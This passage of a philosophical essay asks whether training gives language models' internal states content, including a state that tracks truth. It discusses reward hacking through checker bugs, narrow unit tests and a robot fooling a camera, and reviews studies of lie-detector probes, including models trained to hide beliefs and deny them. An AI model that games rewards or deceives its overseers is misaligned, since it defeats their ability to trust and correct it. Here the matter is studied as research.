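The model learned to use the descriptions well in only six of the nine training runs. But the experiment suggests a way to break the tie in the 100 comparisons. If judges differ in how easily an answer can mislead them, and the model has accurate information about those differences, it can earn more reward by tracking both the truth and the judge. This is harder to apply outside arithmetic because someone has to know how easily each judge is misled.

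### Rewards without a judge

Programs can sometimes check an answer without relying on human opinion. A proof checker tests whether each step of a proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, and unit tests run code to see whether it gives the expected results. Shapira and colleagues regard a bias in a reward based on such checks as a failure of specification, because a correct checker would distinguish good answers from bad ones.

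Suppose each of the 100 comparisons pairs a valid proof with an invalid one, a proof checker supplies the labels, and mathematicians would misjudge 10 of the pairs. A state that tracks validity would match all 100 labels, while one that tracks the mathematicians' opinions would match 90, so in this case the reward favours truth over human belief.

A reward from a proof checker still doesn't distinguish a valid proof from a proof that this particular checker accepts. The two are the same unless the checker has a bug, and if the model encounters a bug in training, the reward favours whatever the checker accepts. The checker also can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. If someone formalises a difficult conjecture wrongly and makes it trivial, a model gets the full reward for proving the trivial version.

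Unit tests allow more rival interpretations because they cover only some inputs. Suppose a model has to write a program that sorts lists of numbers, and none of the test lists contains the same number twice. A program that sorts correctly and one that also deletes repeated numbers would both pass every test. The reward therefore can't distinguish a state that tracks correct sorting from one that tracks correct sorting of lists without repeats. A test with a repeated number would separate these two, but other rivals would remain. Calling the second program a specification failure, as Shapira and colleagues' remark suggests, appeals to what the engineers wanted, and the computed reward doesn't include all of that.

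Rewards computed by a program depend least on human belief when the subject is formal, such as mathematical proofs or computer code. A program can also mark answers about capital cities, but someone has to write the list of right answers, so that person's beliefs enter the reward before any answer is marked. If the list gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, the model is rewarded for saying "Sydney".

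### Robots

A robot's success can depend directly on ordinary physical objects. Some companies now build vision-language-action models, which control robots directly. Google has Gemini Robotics, for example, and Physical Intelligence has its π-series. The training data for these models combine pictures and text with information about the robot's own body, records of how it moved and descriptions of its tasks. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training selects some of these models' states because they help to choose actions that bring about particular outcomes in the world. A language model that only sends commands to a separately controlled body gains no such states from doing so.

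If the reward depends on whether a cup ends up on a shelf, the cup links the robot's action to its reward, as the peanut did for Dretske's animal. In this important respect, a model trained this way is like the frog and unlike a model that has only predicted text. But if the model learns only to reproduce recorded movements, the loss measures how well its movements match the record, whether or not a cup moves.

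A thought experiment by Coelho Mollo and Millière supports this distinction. They imagine a model trained on extensive recordings of people's sensory and motor signals. They say this would not be enough to give its states content about the world, because the model would learn only from records of others' interactions with things.

They have little doubt, however, about an agent that Hill and colleagues trained in 2020 in a three-dimensional virtual environment. The agent first looked at unfamiliar objects and received their names, for example "This is a dax". The agent and the objects were then moved to random positions, and the agent was instructed, for example, to pick up a dax. Its reward depended on whether it did so. Information about how people use the word "dax" would not have been enough, because the agent also had to find the right object.

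For a physical robot, a person or device still has to judge whether the task succeeded. If the judgement relies on a camera, a gripper held in front of the lens might make the cup appear to be on the shelf. If this were rewarded during training, the updates would favour a state that tracks how things look to the camera, much as in the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. A weight sensor in the shelf would prevent this, but any object as heavy as the cup would trigger it. Using both devices leaves fewer ways to earn the reward without moving the cup. The remaining interpretations of the robot's state, such as "cup" and "object with this shape and weight", are more like "fly" and "flying food" in the frog's case, and the choice between them seldom affects whether the state is wrong.

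## Whether a training history is necessary or sufficient for content

On a teleosemantic theory, a robot's state can be about a cup because of what happened while the robot was learning to move cups. A second robot with the same weights but no training would have no state about a cup. Some philosophers reject the theory because they think that what a system represents now can't depend so heavily on its past. Others object that even the right training history wouldn't be enough to give a state content.

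### Swampman and the lucky model

Donald Davidson published the best-known thought experiment on this subject in 1987. By sheer chance, a lightning strike in a swamp produces an exact duplicate of a living person. This Swampman talks just as the person would have done, although he has no ancestors and has never learned anything. The objection to teleosemantics is then:

1. Swampman is physically the same as an ordinary person and behaves in the same way.
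2. Anything that is physically the same as a person with thoughts, and behaves the same, also has thoughts.
3. Swampman has no history of selection or learning.
4. So thoughts, and their contents, don't require such a history.

Cappelen and Dever mention a related problem in *Making AI Intelligible* (2024). People think about iPads, which played no part in human evolution. A theory that also counts learning can explain such thoughts, but Swampman hasn't learned anything either.

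Coelho Mollo and Millière adapt the story to language models. Suppose that the random initial weights of an untrained model all happen to match those of a fully trained one. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that the untrained model's states have no content, for two reasons. The states have no causal connection to the world when the model comes into existence, and they have no functions because nothing selected them.

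The lack of causal connections wouldn't last. Once someone who knows about Oslo types a question about it, the city is one of the causes of the model's states. The lack of functions is therefore the more important reason. On the account that Williams uses, a system's history sets its standard of success. The lucky model has no history, so nothing determines whether its task is to produce probable text or true answers. If it calls Sydney the capital of Australia, there is no standard by which the model itself has failed.

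In a second version, a model is only pre-trained but happens to end up with the same weights as a model that has also had preference tuning. Coelho Mollo and Millière think the untuned model's states have whatever contents pre-training can provide, but lack any contents that the tuned model's states have because of human judges.

The drawback of these verdicts is that two identical files of weights can differ in content. This isn't absurd in itself, since two indistinguishable prints can be photographs of different people, such as identical twins. But the two models give the same probabilities for every prompt, so the difference in content can't explain any difference in what they do. At most, it can help explain why the trained model behaves as it does. That model tends to give true answers because training favoured weights that produced them, whereas the lucky model's accuracy is a coincidence.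 Contents that depend on history are of no use to someone who wants contents to explain only how a network gets from a prompt to an answer.

### Miracles, feedback and drifting gas

*Teleosemantics & Swampman*, by Abram Demski, describes Papineau's reply to Swampman. Papineau takes teleosemantics to be a theory of what content actually is, much as "water is H2O" is a claim about what water is. Imagining a different chemical that behaves just like water doesn't show that water isn't H2O. Likewise, a theory of content has to fit the thinkers that exist, not every creature we can imagine.

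This reply is reasonable for Swampman, since nobody will ever meet one, but it helps less with language models. People copy and modify model weights every day, and two models could in practice have the same weights but different histories.

According to Landau and Keren, Shea accepts that a new Swampman wouldn't immediately have settled contents. Swampman could acquire them once he began learning from the consequences of his behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière say the lucky model could likewise acquire settled contents if someone fine-tuned it.

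The lucky model could take much longer than Swampman to acquire content, because a living brain keeps learning, while engineers usually release a language model with fixed weights. Millions of people could use the model without changing it, so on this account its states might never acquire content. A little fine-tuning wouldn't give content to all its states at once. Tuning it on questions about capital cities could give functions to the states that helped answer them, but a state that tracked the boiling points of liquids would still lack a function.

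Demski, who had proposed that a symbol means what it has been optimised to reflect, distinguishes two senses of "optimised". Something is historically optimised if a past process optimised it. It is structurally optimised if we can predict its features well by assuming that it serves a purpose, whatever its past. For example, we can predict a chess grandmaster's moves by assuming that they want to win. Swampman is structurally but not historically optimised.

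Structural optimisation counts too many things as meaningful. Given enough space and time, drifting gas will somewhere form the symbols "1+1=2" for an instant. The hypothesis of a purpose predicts this patch of gas at this moment very well, even though it predicts gas in general badly, and Demski thinks, with some hesitation, that we have to be able to consider things individually. If so, anyone who accepts structural optimisation must accept that the gas means something. The alternative, requiring historical optimisation, implies that Swampman's first thoughts don't refer to anything. Demski regards this as a choice rather than a dilemma and draws no firm conclusion.

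James Diacoumis, who prompted the post, suggests in a comment that Swampman also differs from the gas in having mechanisms that produce internal states and mechanisms that use them. On this view, the lucky model's states would also have content, because its later layers use the states that its earlier layers produce. But, as Diacoumis recognises, a system's present structure may fit several accounts of what its states are for. Wherever the text is true, the hypothesis that a model is built to predict text fits as well as the hypothesis that it is built to answer truthfully. A training history can at least show which outputs earned a lower loss or a higher reward, which gives us more reason to choose one content over another.

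### Copied, merged, distilled and pruned models

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, gives an example of identical models that doesn't depend on an extraordinary coincidence. Suppose a pre-trained model is already so good at dialogue that fine-tuning doesn't change its weights. If only fine-tuned models can refer to the world, the fine-tuned model refers and the original doesn't, although they are identical. People then upload both to the internet and make copies, and copies of those copies. Some of these identical files would understand language and others wouldn't, which Søgaard considers absurd.

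The example is hard to produce with direct preference optimisation, because training on each pair of answers pushes their probabilities apart. But it could easily happen in reinforcement learning that compares each answer's reward with the average for the same question. If the model gets every answer right, no answer is better than average, so the reward produces no update.

A defender of the historical view can say that the chatbot's states went through a test that the original's didn't. The feedback would have changed them if they had led to wrong answers, so it maintained them much as natural selection maintains an established trait. On Millikan's theory, copies of the chatbot inherit these functions because they exist as a result of what it did. The objection also applies less directly to Coelho Mollo and Millière than Søgaard suggests, because they allow pre-training to provide some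 contents.

The historical view can explain why the two models differ, but tracing the history of a particular copy may be difficult. Many storage services keep only one physical copy of identical files, so a person who asks for the chatbot may receive data that someone uploaded as the original. A defender of the historical view must decide whether that download descends from the model it is named after or the model whose data it contains.

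Merging makes ancestry more complicated. Engineers can take two models that they have fine-tuned from the same parent and average their weights:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta_1 + \theta_2)$$

No training step produced the merged model's combination of weights. The nearest biological comparison is a child, whose heart has the function of pumping blood even though nobody has had exactly the same genes before. If a state plays the same role in both parent models and in the merged model, the merged model plausibly inherits its function. A state that appears only because of the averaging has no counterpart in the parents from which to inherit a function. It could still acquire one if engineers made many merged models and kept this one because of what the state did, which would be closer to natural selection than gradient descent is.

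In distillation, a small "student" network learns to reproduce the probabilities of a larger "teacher". The student has a training history, but perhaps no human judge scored its answers. Suppose judges trained the teacher to answer that Canberra is the capital of Australia but never corrected its answer that Casablanca is the capital of Morocco. The student gets the lowest loss by copying both answers, so its own history favours states that track the teacher's answers over states that track the facts. To connect the student's states to Canberra, a historical theory has to include the judges who trained the teacher. Similarly, it has to include the people who wrote the original text if pre-training is to give a model states about the world.

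Pruning removes weights or units that have little effect. Suppose engineers remove every connection through which later layers use a model's state for latitude. On a theory like Millikan's, the state can keep the function of tracking latitude, just as a heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping. On a theory that requires the network to use the state, the state no longer represents anything. If engineers pruned the lucky model in the same way, its state would have neither a training history nor a use.

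### What history might leave out

A shared training history doesn't guarantee shared contents. Søgaard imagines two models that start from different random weights and train on the same text, including the sentence "Benny slams the door". One learns to predict "door" from "slams", while the other wrongly learns to predict it from "Benny". A theory on which content depends only on the training text couldn't distinguish the two models. Teleosemantic theories can, because on these theories content also depends on what training selected each state to do.

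Goldstein and Levinstein point out that training differs from natural selection because mutations are random, while gradient descent changes weights in the direction that lowers the loss. This difference doesn't matter for selected functions, which depend on why something persisted, not on whether it first appeared at random. If a breeder edited a gene to make a plant resist frost, and later generations survived because of it, frost resistance would be a function of the gene.

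*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) raises a more basic concern, that selection can determine what a state represents only if something already uses the state in an organised way. Teleosemantics may therefore explain why an existing representation has one content rather than another without explaining how representations arose in the first place. In a neural network, though, organised use needn't exist before selection begins. Even before training, later layers respond to the states of earlier ones, though not in any useful way, and each update then adjusts both how those states are produced and how they are used. This doesn't establish when the states become representations.

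### Intentions behind words

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that a model's words have no meaning, whatever training it has had:

1. Words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if their producer has suitable intentions and beliefs about what they mean.
2. Language models don't have such intentions or beliefs.
3. So the outputs of language models are meaningless.

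To support the claim about intentions, they imagine that Sita sees something in a window, takes it for a flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat. What Sita said still seems false, so her intention, not her listeners' interpretation, determined what "bat" meant. The intention needn't be conscious. It is enough that Sita has separate concepts for the animal and the baseball bat, and that her concept of the animal explains why she said the word.

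Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons why models may lack even this simple kind of intention. Tokenizing text discards information about which units have a meaning. The vector for "bat" is the same in both senses of the word. And a transformer operates only on sequences of numbers, so it cannot distinguish numbers that stand for words from those that stand for amino acids or the brain activity of a fish.

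The point about "bat" holds only for the vector that enters the network. As Grindrod notes in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, attention makes later states depend on the surrounding words, so they can differ between the two senses. If the state for the animal leads the model to write "bat", it seems to play the same role as Sita's concept. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that this state isn't about bats, since they hold that models store no information about objects outside language. But then the argument depends on a prior claim about the content of internal states, which the facts about tokens don't establish.

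They explain the apparent meaning of a model's answers as pretence. If an ant's trail happened to spell Sita's sentence, we could read it as though a competent speaker had written it, and we do the same with a chatbot's answers. They call the result "ersatz meaning". This may explain how we understand the answers, but not why they are so often true. We can learn about bats from a model's answer, but we couldn't learn what was in the window from an ant's trail. Something in the model or its history has to explain this difference.

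### Encounters with the world

Cojocariu also denies that training connects a model's internal states to the world, but for reasons that have nothing to do with intentions:

1. In the animals that made teleosemantics convincing, the world tests the internal states and the animal's own needs set the standard of success.
2. A language model has only a connection to the world that it inherits from the people who write and judge text.
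3. The theory takes an animal's connection to the world for granted and redescribes it in terms of functions.
4. So even if a model's states satisfy the theory's conditions, this doesn't connect them to the world.

This argument rests on a phenomenological view, which starts from experience as the subject lives it. A cat stalking a mouse experiences the mouse without words. A child gets to know cats by seeing, touching and perhaps fearing them, and only later attaches the word "cat" to what she already knows. Language conveys only the part of this experience that people can share. Cojocariu concludes that no amount of skill with words can recover the rest, just as drawing a map from other maps preserves the geography without giving the mapmaker any experience of the place.

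One problem with the argument is that a theory can apply to more than the cases that made it convincing. Shea's theory, for example, also covers the rat whose lever-pressing does nothing for its survival. Cojocariu groups together features that can occur separately in robots. A robot that learns by moving real cups can be tested against the world, even though it has no need of cups.

A second problem is that people can think about things nobody has encountered, such as living dinosaurs. Cojocariu could answer that palaeontologists have handled bones and seen lizards, and that words connect these experiences to dinosaurs. But that answer implies that content can extend beyond experience through a chain of links. Cojocariu would then need to explain why a chain that begins with other people's experiences can't do the same for a model.

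Cojocariu's most interesting claim may be compatible with teleosemantics. He holds that the cat is in touch with the mouse without having any representational content. If so, "grounding" in his sense is different from content, and a model could lack grounding and still have states that are accurate or inaccurate about mice.

### Meaning from the people who wrote the text

Some philosophers think that a model's words can have meaning whether or not its internal states do. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, develop a view that they call bibliotechnism. It holds that language models, like libraries and photocopiers, pass on what people have written and have no beliefs, desires or intentions of their own. Their argument that such a model can still produce meaningful text has roughly these steps:

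1. People gave the words in the training text their meanings.
2. A copy of a meaningful text is meaningful if it has the right causal connection to the original, even if someone makes the copy by accident.
3. A language model reuses words from its training text and combines them by a process that depends on whether that text was intelligible.
4. So the model's new sentences can inherit their meaning from the people who wrote the text.

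Two programs illustrate the right connection. The first picks single words at random from a library. If it happens to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", each word inherits a meaning, but the order is an accident, so Lederman and Mahowald judge that the sentence means nothing. The second program takes that sentence from a book and replaces the name, giving "Plato was born in 1564". The new sentence is false but meaningful, because the program preserves the original's grammar. Language models preserve much more than grammar. They nearly always produce intelligible text, and would produce gibberish if they had been trained on gibberish.

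Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that models respond to statistics and not to intelligibility. If English had the same grammar and word patterns but its words had completely different meanings, a model would presumably learn the same weights and print the same text. But a photocopier would also make the same marks, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies are meaningful. The objection therefore doesn't show that a model's words lack inherited meanings, though it does suggest that those meanings come from the people who wrote the text and not from anything the model detects.

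The harder problem for bibliotechnism, as Lederman and Mahowald themselves argue, is that models can invent names. They asked ChatGPT to choose a real historical figure, make up a new name for that person and give some facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who took part in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died on the scaffold. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but nobody in the training text had used it for him, so ChatGPT can't have copied its reference from anyone else.

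Lederman and Mahowald think that the name would still refer to Robespierre if a random process had produced the same prompt, which would mean that the user's intentions aren't what give the name its reference. It also isn't enough for reference that readers can learn something from the word. If a species of frog evolved to croak only before rain, and the croak sounded like "rain", people could use it to forecast the weather, but the croak wouldn't be an English word.

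The intentions of the model's designers are another candidate for what fixes content. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that ChatGPT's sentences can be true or false because its designers made it to produce true and relevant answers. In the essay's example, a father and son, both called Samuel, share an email account. When their bank's computer sends a message to "Samuel", the name refers to one of them in particular, although nobody at the bank was thinking of either. But the essay denies that an accidental duplicate of a language model would produce any true sentences.

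Lederman and Mahowald object that one team might build a model to measure how probable sentences are, while another builds the same model as a chatbot. It would be odd if only the chatbot's text were meaningful. This is a version of the problem with identical files, except that the designers' plans differ instead of the training. Designers' intentions are even less help in explaining what internal states represent, because those intentions concern the system as a whole.

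### Joining an existing language

Grindrod accepts that pre-training probably doesn't give a model's internal states the functions that teleosemantics requires. A model could learn to predict sentences in an artificial language whose words referred to nothing. But he argues that the model's outputs could still be meaningful, because a speaker's words can get their meaning from a language that already exists.

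Grindrod develops the idea in two ways. The first comes from Gareth Evans, who thought that each name belongs to a practice with a shared body of information about whoever has the name. Some people, the producers, know the person and can add information from their own experience, while others, the consumers, rely on what the producers have passed on. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle". Grindrod proposes that language models are consumers of every name they use, and so depend on producers just as we do when we talk about Aristotle.

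Evans also required speakers to intend to take part in a particular practice, which Grindrod drops. Something else must then settle which Aristotle a model's output refers to when several people share the name, and Grindrod suggests that later parts of the conversation might. A consumer also has to store the information that goes with a name. If a model stores the information that Aristotle taught Alexander, some of its internal states seem to be about Aristotle. To keep outputs and internal states separate, Grindrod would need to explain how a model can store this information without representing what it is about.

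Grindrod's other proposal avoids this difficulty by using Millikan's theory of language instead of her theory of internal states. On that theory, words survive because they are useful to both speakers and hearers. People keep saying "rain", for example, because it helps them tell one another about rain. A new use of the word has this function if the word's past usefulness helps explain why someone or something produced it again, even if the speaker had no particular thought.

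An ant's trail fails this test because the history of the word doesn't explain the trail. Grindrod thinks that a program that chooses each word based only on the previous word also fails, because it doesn't capture why people use words as they do. A large language model passes if the factors that led people to use a word also shape the model's choice of it. This is the most plausible account of how a model with no states about the world could still write meaningful sentences. But it concerns only the sentences, and doesn't settle whether the internal state that produced a false sentence is also false.

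### Content as the best explanation of behaviour

Interpretationism starts from behaviour instead of history. According to this view, which Lederman and Mahowald associate with Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well. A good explanation makes accurate predictions, covers a wide range of circumstances and is easy to use. The hypothesis that an apple wants to reach the ground explains its fall badly, because we can't say independently when apples have this desire. Attributing a desire for coffee to a person works much better, since it predicts that they will buy some and stop after a few cups.

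Lederman and Mahowald don't commit to interpretationism, but they argue that if it is true, there is evidence that language models have attitudes such as beliefs and intentions. Describing a model as a token predictor may be accurate, but it is a very impractical way to predict how the model will respond to a mathematical problem. The model's attitudes would also explain how "Marion Starlight" refers to Robespierre, because the model could intend to refer to him.

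On this view, the lucky model has exactly the same beliefs as the trained one because it would behave in the same way, so a history of training is unnecessary. Training isn't sufficient either, because a trained model could still behave too erratically for the hypothesis to work. Training would cause the behaviour and provide evidence about it, but it wouldn't be part of what gives the model its beliefs.

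Interpretationism doesn't determine what any particular internal state represents. Lederman and Mahowald stress that a belief needn't correspond to a single part of the system, so a model could believe that Canberra is the capital of Australia even if no probe could find a state with that content. Interpretationists also have to choose between rival explanations of the same behaviour. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków, a model that continued to answer "Warsaw" might have an outdated belief, or it might simply be giving the most common continuation. One could tell the model about the move and see what else changed. If it then placed the Polish parliament in Kraków and wrote about ministers leaving Warsaw, an outdated belief would predict this better than a habit of completing one phrase. But a sufficiently detailed account of how people write after hearing such news might predict the same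 answers, and interpretationists would then favour the belief because it is the easier explanation to use.

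## What follows for claims that a model tracks truth

A model could have accurate states about many things without having any state for truth. For example, a state that correctly represents Canberra as a capital is about Canberra, not about truth. To track truth, the model also needs a state that marks sentences as true or false whatever their subject, like a tick or a cross beside each one. This state must vary with whether the sentences are true, and later layers must use it because it varies in that way. It must also be able to be wrong, so that it can mark a false sentence as true.

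Such a state could represent at least four things that ordinary test sentences don't distinguish: that a sentence is true, that people widely assert it, that a judge would probably approve of it, or that the present speaker would say it. When the speaker is a helpful assistant, all four apply to "Paris is in France" and none applies to "Paris is in Peru". They differ only in unusual cases. For example, many people falsely assert that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and judges who share the misconception would approve. A second-century astronomer wouldn't have said that the Earth goes round the Sun, although it does.

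### Building a truth probe

To build a truth probe, researchers usually start with statements that they have labelled true or false. They run each statement through the language model and record the activation $h$ at its last token in a chosen layer. Information flows only forwards through the text, so the last position is the only one that can reflect the whole statement. They then look for weights $w$ and a constant $b$ such that

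$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. The weights define a direction in activation space, and a statement's score depends on how far along it the activation lies.

In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained more complex probes on 6,084 statements about subjects such as animals, cities and inventions. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt these probes for LLaMA 30b, training them on all subjects but one and testing them on the other. Accuracy ranged from 69 to 97 per cent, and was 81 to 83 per cent for scientific facts. On negated scientific facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", it fell to between 37 and 41 per cent, worse than guessing. Adding the original scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts only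 to between 53 and 60 per cent.

Burns and colleagues had proposed a method in 2022 that needs no labels. It pairs each statement $x^+$ with its negation $x^-$ and trains a probe to minimise the average of

$$\big(1 - p(x^+) - p(x^-)\big)^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The left-hand term is small when the two scores add up to about 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The other term discourages the probe from scoring everything 0.5. Burns and colleagues reported that the probe's accuracy was often above 80 per cent and slightly higher than that of the models' own answers, which suggested that a model's internal states could represent the truth while its output was false.

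But a probe that gives 0.99 to every sentence without a negation and 0.01 to every sentence with one has a loss of only 0.0001. Levinstein and Herrmann found almost this in the last layer of LLaMA 30b, where the average scores were 0.97 and 0.04 and accuracy was 55 per cent. Burns and colleagues had included a step to hide which sentences contained negations, but it didn't work here. Even a probe that avoided this problem might detect what most people believe, since people who believe a statement usually disbelieve its negation.

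Marks and Tegmark reported in 2023 that true and false statements separate along straight directions in a model's activations. The same two philosophers, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that the direction seemed to differ between plain and negated statements about cities. Later work by Bürger and colleagues suggests why. They model an activation as

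$$h \approx \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau\, p\, t_P$$

where $\mu$ is an average, $\tau$ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and $p$ is 1 for plain statements and −1 for negated ones. The direction $t_G$ carries truth in general, while $t_P$ reverses under negation. A probe fitted only to plain statements would roughly learn the sum $t_G + t_P$. Its score for a negated statement, measured from the average, would then be

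$$\tau\,(t_G - t_P)\cdot(t_G + t_P) = \tau\,\big(\|t_G\|^2 - \|t_P\|^2\big)$$

If $t_P$ is the longer of the two, true negated statements score lower than false ones. This could explain accuracies below 50 per cent.

*Social Priors* (2026) used Bürger's method to fit a single general direction to Qwen3-32B from statements about cities, Spanish translations and the negations of both. It then applied that direction unchanged inside 15 models, including versions with further training. On 200 new statements, the chance that a random true statement scored higher than a random false one (the AUROC) was between 0.94 and 1.00. But when the threshold was set to let through 1 per cent of false statements, only half of the true ones passed in the median model.

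Some of these models had each learned one of four competing descriptions of the world. In all 12 cases the researchers could test, negating the claims lowered scores for the description a model had learned and raised them for the other three. Competing descriptions can't all be true, so the direction seems to follow what training led the model to accept. We would expect this if the model's internal state represents truth but can be wrong, and also if it represents what the training text asserted.

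Other probes have done less well. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested 16 models on three new datasets and found that common methods gave no reliable direction that carried over to new settings. Sometimes asking the model directly worked better. They also found a third signal, for statements that are neither true nor false, which a probe with only two labels would miss.

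### Truth or the part a model is playing

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tried to separate truth from what the current speaker would say. They told three models to play 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and an astronomer who follows Ptolemy. Each model also answered the same questions as an ordinary assistant, for a total of 8,916 true and false answers.

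For Llama 3.3 70B, most earlier probes had an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.94 on these answers. But every false answer followed an instruction to play a character and every true one followed an instruction to be helpful, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. The researchers therefore placed both answers after the instruction to play a character. The AUROC of one probe, which reads the model's activations while the model answers the question "Did you lie?", fell from 0.90 to 0.33.

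They then built sets of examples in which truth conflicted with one other property at a time. In one set, the correct answer to a sum broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer followed it. Nearly every earlier probe scored the wrong answers higher, apparently because it had learned to detect obedience, which usually goes with truth in an honest assistant. The only exception gave reversed readings elsewhere too.

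The researchers' own probe was also trained on examples in which an instruction called for the wrong answer. Its AUROC was 0.98 on the characters, whichever instruction came first, and 1.00 on all three sets of conflicts. The perfect scores are unsurprising because the training data broke the same links between truth and other properties. The result for the characters is better evidence because the probe was trained only on statements about cities, translations and chemical symbols.

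Lies that a model is trained to tell are harder to detect than lies it is prompted to tell. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained models to hide what they treated as true. One model assumed that its user was a woman and used feminine endings when it translated into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. Three detectors that use activations or answer probabilities had balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85 on prompted lies, where 0.5 is chance. Their accuracies fell to between 0.50 and 0.65 on the trained lies.

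A fourth detector, a language model that read the written reasoning, reached 0.82. The comparison favoured this detector, because Cooney and colleagues had used the written reasoning to confirm that the models held the hidden beliefs. This problem is hard to avoid, since checking that a false statement is a lie requires some other way to find out what the model believes. Cooney and colleagues also corrected an earlier report that a probe caught at least 96 per cent of lies with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. After they fixed an error in how the probe's threshold was set, it caught 73 per cent.

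A reliable truth probe could still miss deception because some models can reliably mislead people without saying anything false, as Berger (2026) shows in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*.

Another approach is to translate a model's internal activity into ordinary text instead of a single score. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen and colleagues trained language models to do this. *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a March 2026 post by Neel Nanda and two co-authors, describes difficulties with using these models. Translation also doesn't remove the problem of rival contents. If a tool describes an activation as "the model thinks this is false", someone still has to check whether the activation tracks falsity or disapproval.

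### Four standards for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards, each a matter of degree, for deciding whether it is useful to call an internal state a belief.

- **Accuracy.** Readings of the state should mostly be correct on questions where the model is in a position to know the answer.
- **Coherence.** The readings should fit together. If a model believes that Paris is in France, it should disbelieve the negation, and rewording a sentence shouldn't change the result.
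- **Uniformity.** The same way of reading the state should work for cities, numbers and any other subject.
- **Use.** The model should rely on the state, in the way one relies on a belief, to work out what to write.

In one proposed test for use, a model has to choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple for a walk in the rain. Researchers push its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model uses that representation, it should become more likely to choose the newspaper. Use is difficult to test in general, because an honest speaker and a liar both benefit from true beliefs but do different things with them.

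The new probe by von Klinski and colleagues does well on accuracy and uniformity. One direction worked for subjects from medicine to astronomy, and its average AUROC never fell below 0.90 in any of the three models, though fictional characters were the hardest. The training data included negations, which helps with coherence, but the main tests didn't cover rewordings or sentences joined by "and" or "or". The tests also measured activations without changing them, so they provide no evidence that the models use this direction.

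This experiment also could not separate truth from everything else the probe might detect. Von Klinski and colleagues wanted to test whether a probe could recover something the model demonstrably knew, so they discarded any question that the ordinary assistant got wrong. The true answer was therefore always the one the assistant would give, and usually the one that most people assert and judges approve. The probe distinguished truth from what the character would say, but it might detect what the assistant would say instead of truth.

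This limitation is hard to remove because researchers can label a statement correctly only if they know whether it is true, and informed people already accept most such statements. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that accuracy alone, or coherence alone, is therefore too weak a test. But a state that represents what informed people accept might meet all four standards together, because it could be accurate, coherent, uniform and useful for answering questions.

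### Predicting people who are wrong

Pre-training rewards a model for predicting a falsehood whenever the writer got the facts wrong. It could still favour an internal state that represents truth, because a model that has to imitate both informed and misinformed writers may predict their text better if it represents the facts separately from what the writer believes.

Suppose the training text covers 1,000 facts and comes from 20 groups of writers, and each group is wrong about a different set of 50 facts. Storing every group's opinions separately takes 20,000 entries. Storing the facts once and then each group's mistakes takes 1,000 + 20 × 50 = 2,000. The network can then predict what a writer who is wrong about Australia's capital will say by looking up the correct capital, checking the writer's group and adjusting the answer.

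Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, describe a benefit that doesn't depend on saving storage. If false statements tend to appear near other false statements, recognising one helps to predict the next. They trained small transformers on sequences such as "France, Paris, Churchill, British". With probability $\rho$, both answers in a sequence were correct, and otherwise both were random. When there are very many possible answers, a network that knows which kind of sequence it is reading saves

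$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho\log_2\rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

bits in predicting the second answer. This is the cost of merging two states, as in the ferry example, when the states lead to almost entirely different predictions. The saving is 1 bit if half the sequences are true and about 0.08 bits if 99 per cent are.

When 99 per cent of the training sequences were true, the networks memorised the correct answers within about 1,000 batches, but a linear probe could distinguish true sequences from false ones only after about 7,500. This distinction never appeared when every sequence was true, so it was the falsehoods in the training text that led the network to encode truth.

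Ravfogel and colleagues found signs of the same thing in Llama 3 8B, an ordinary language model. When a prompt began with two false sentences instead of two true ones, the correct answer to a later sentence was about 4.5 times less probable. Shifting the activations in the direction from the average for false statements to the average for true ones tended to make the correct answer more probable again. This is evidence that the model uses the difference between these activations, which the experiment with the characters did not provide.

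But the "truth" in the small networks was just the most frequent answer, and the falsehoods were random. Similarly, in my example of the 20 groups, 19 are right about every fact, so storing the majority opinion would save exactly as much as storing the facts.

Consistent errors are a harder test. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained networks on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. Krestnikov compared the probability of the correct solution with the total probability of every error the program could have generated. A network that only copied the frequencies would give the correct solution a share of 50 per cent. With random errors, a network with 86 million weights gave it 59.0 per cent. When the errors followed one consistent false rule, the share was 48.8 per cent. In a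 separate experiment with another false rule it was 55.6 per cent, so consistency isn't the only factor. Still, training seems to be much better at filtering out scattered mistakes than shared ones. These figures measure outputs, so a network that gave both solutions equal probability might still distinguish them internally.

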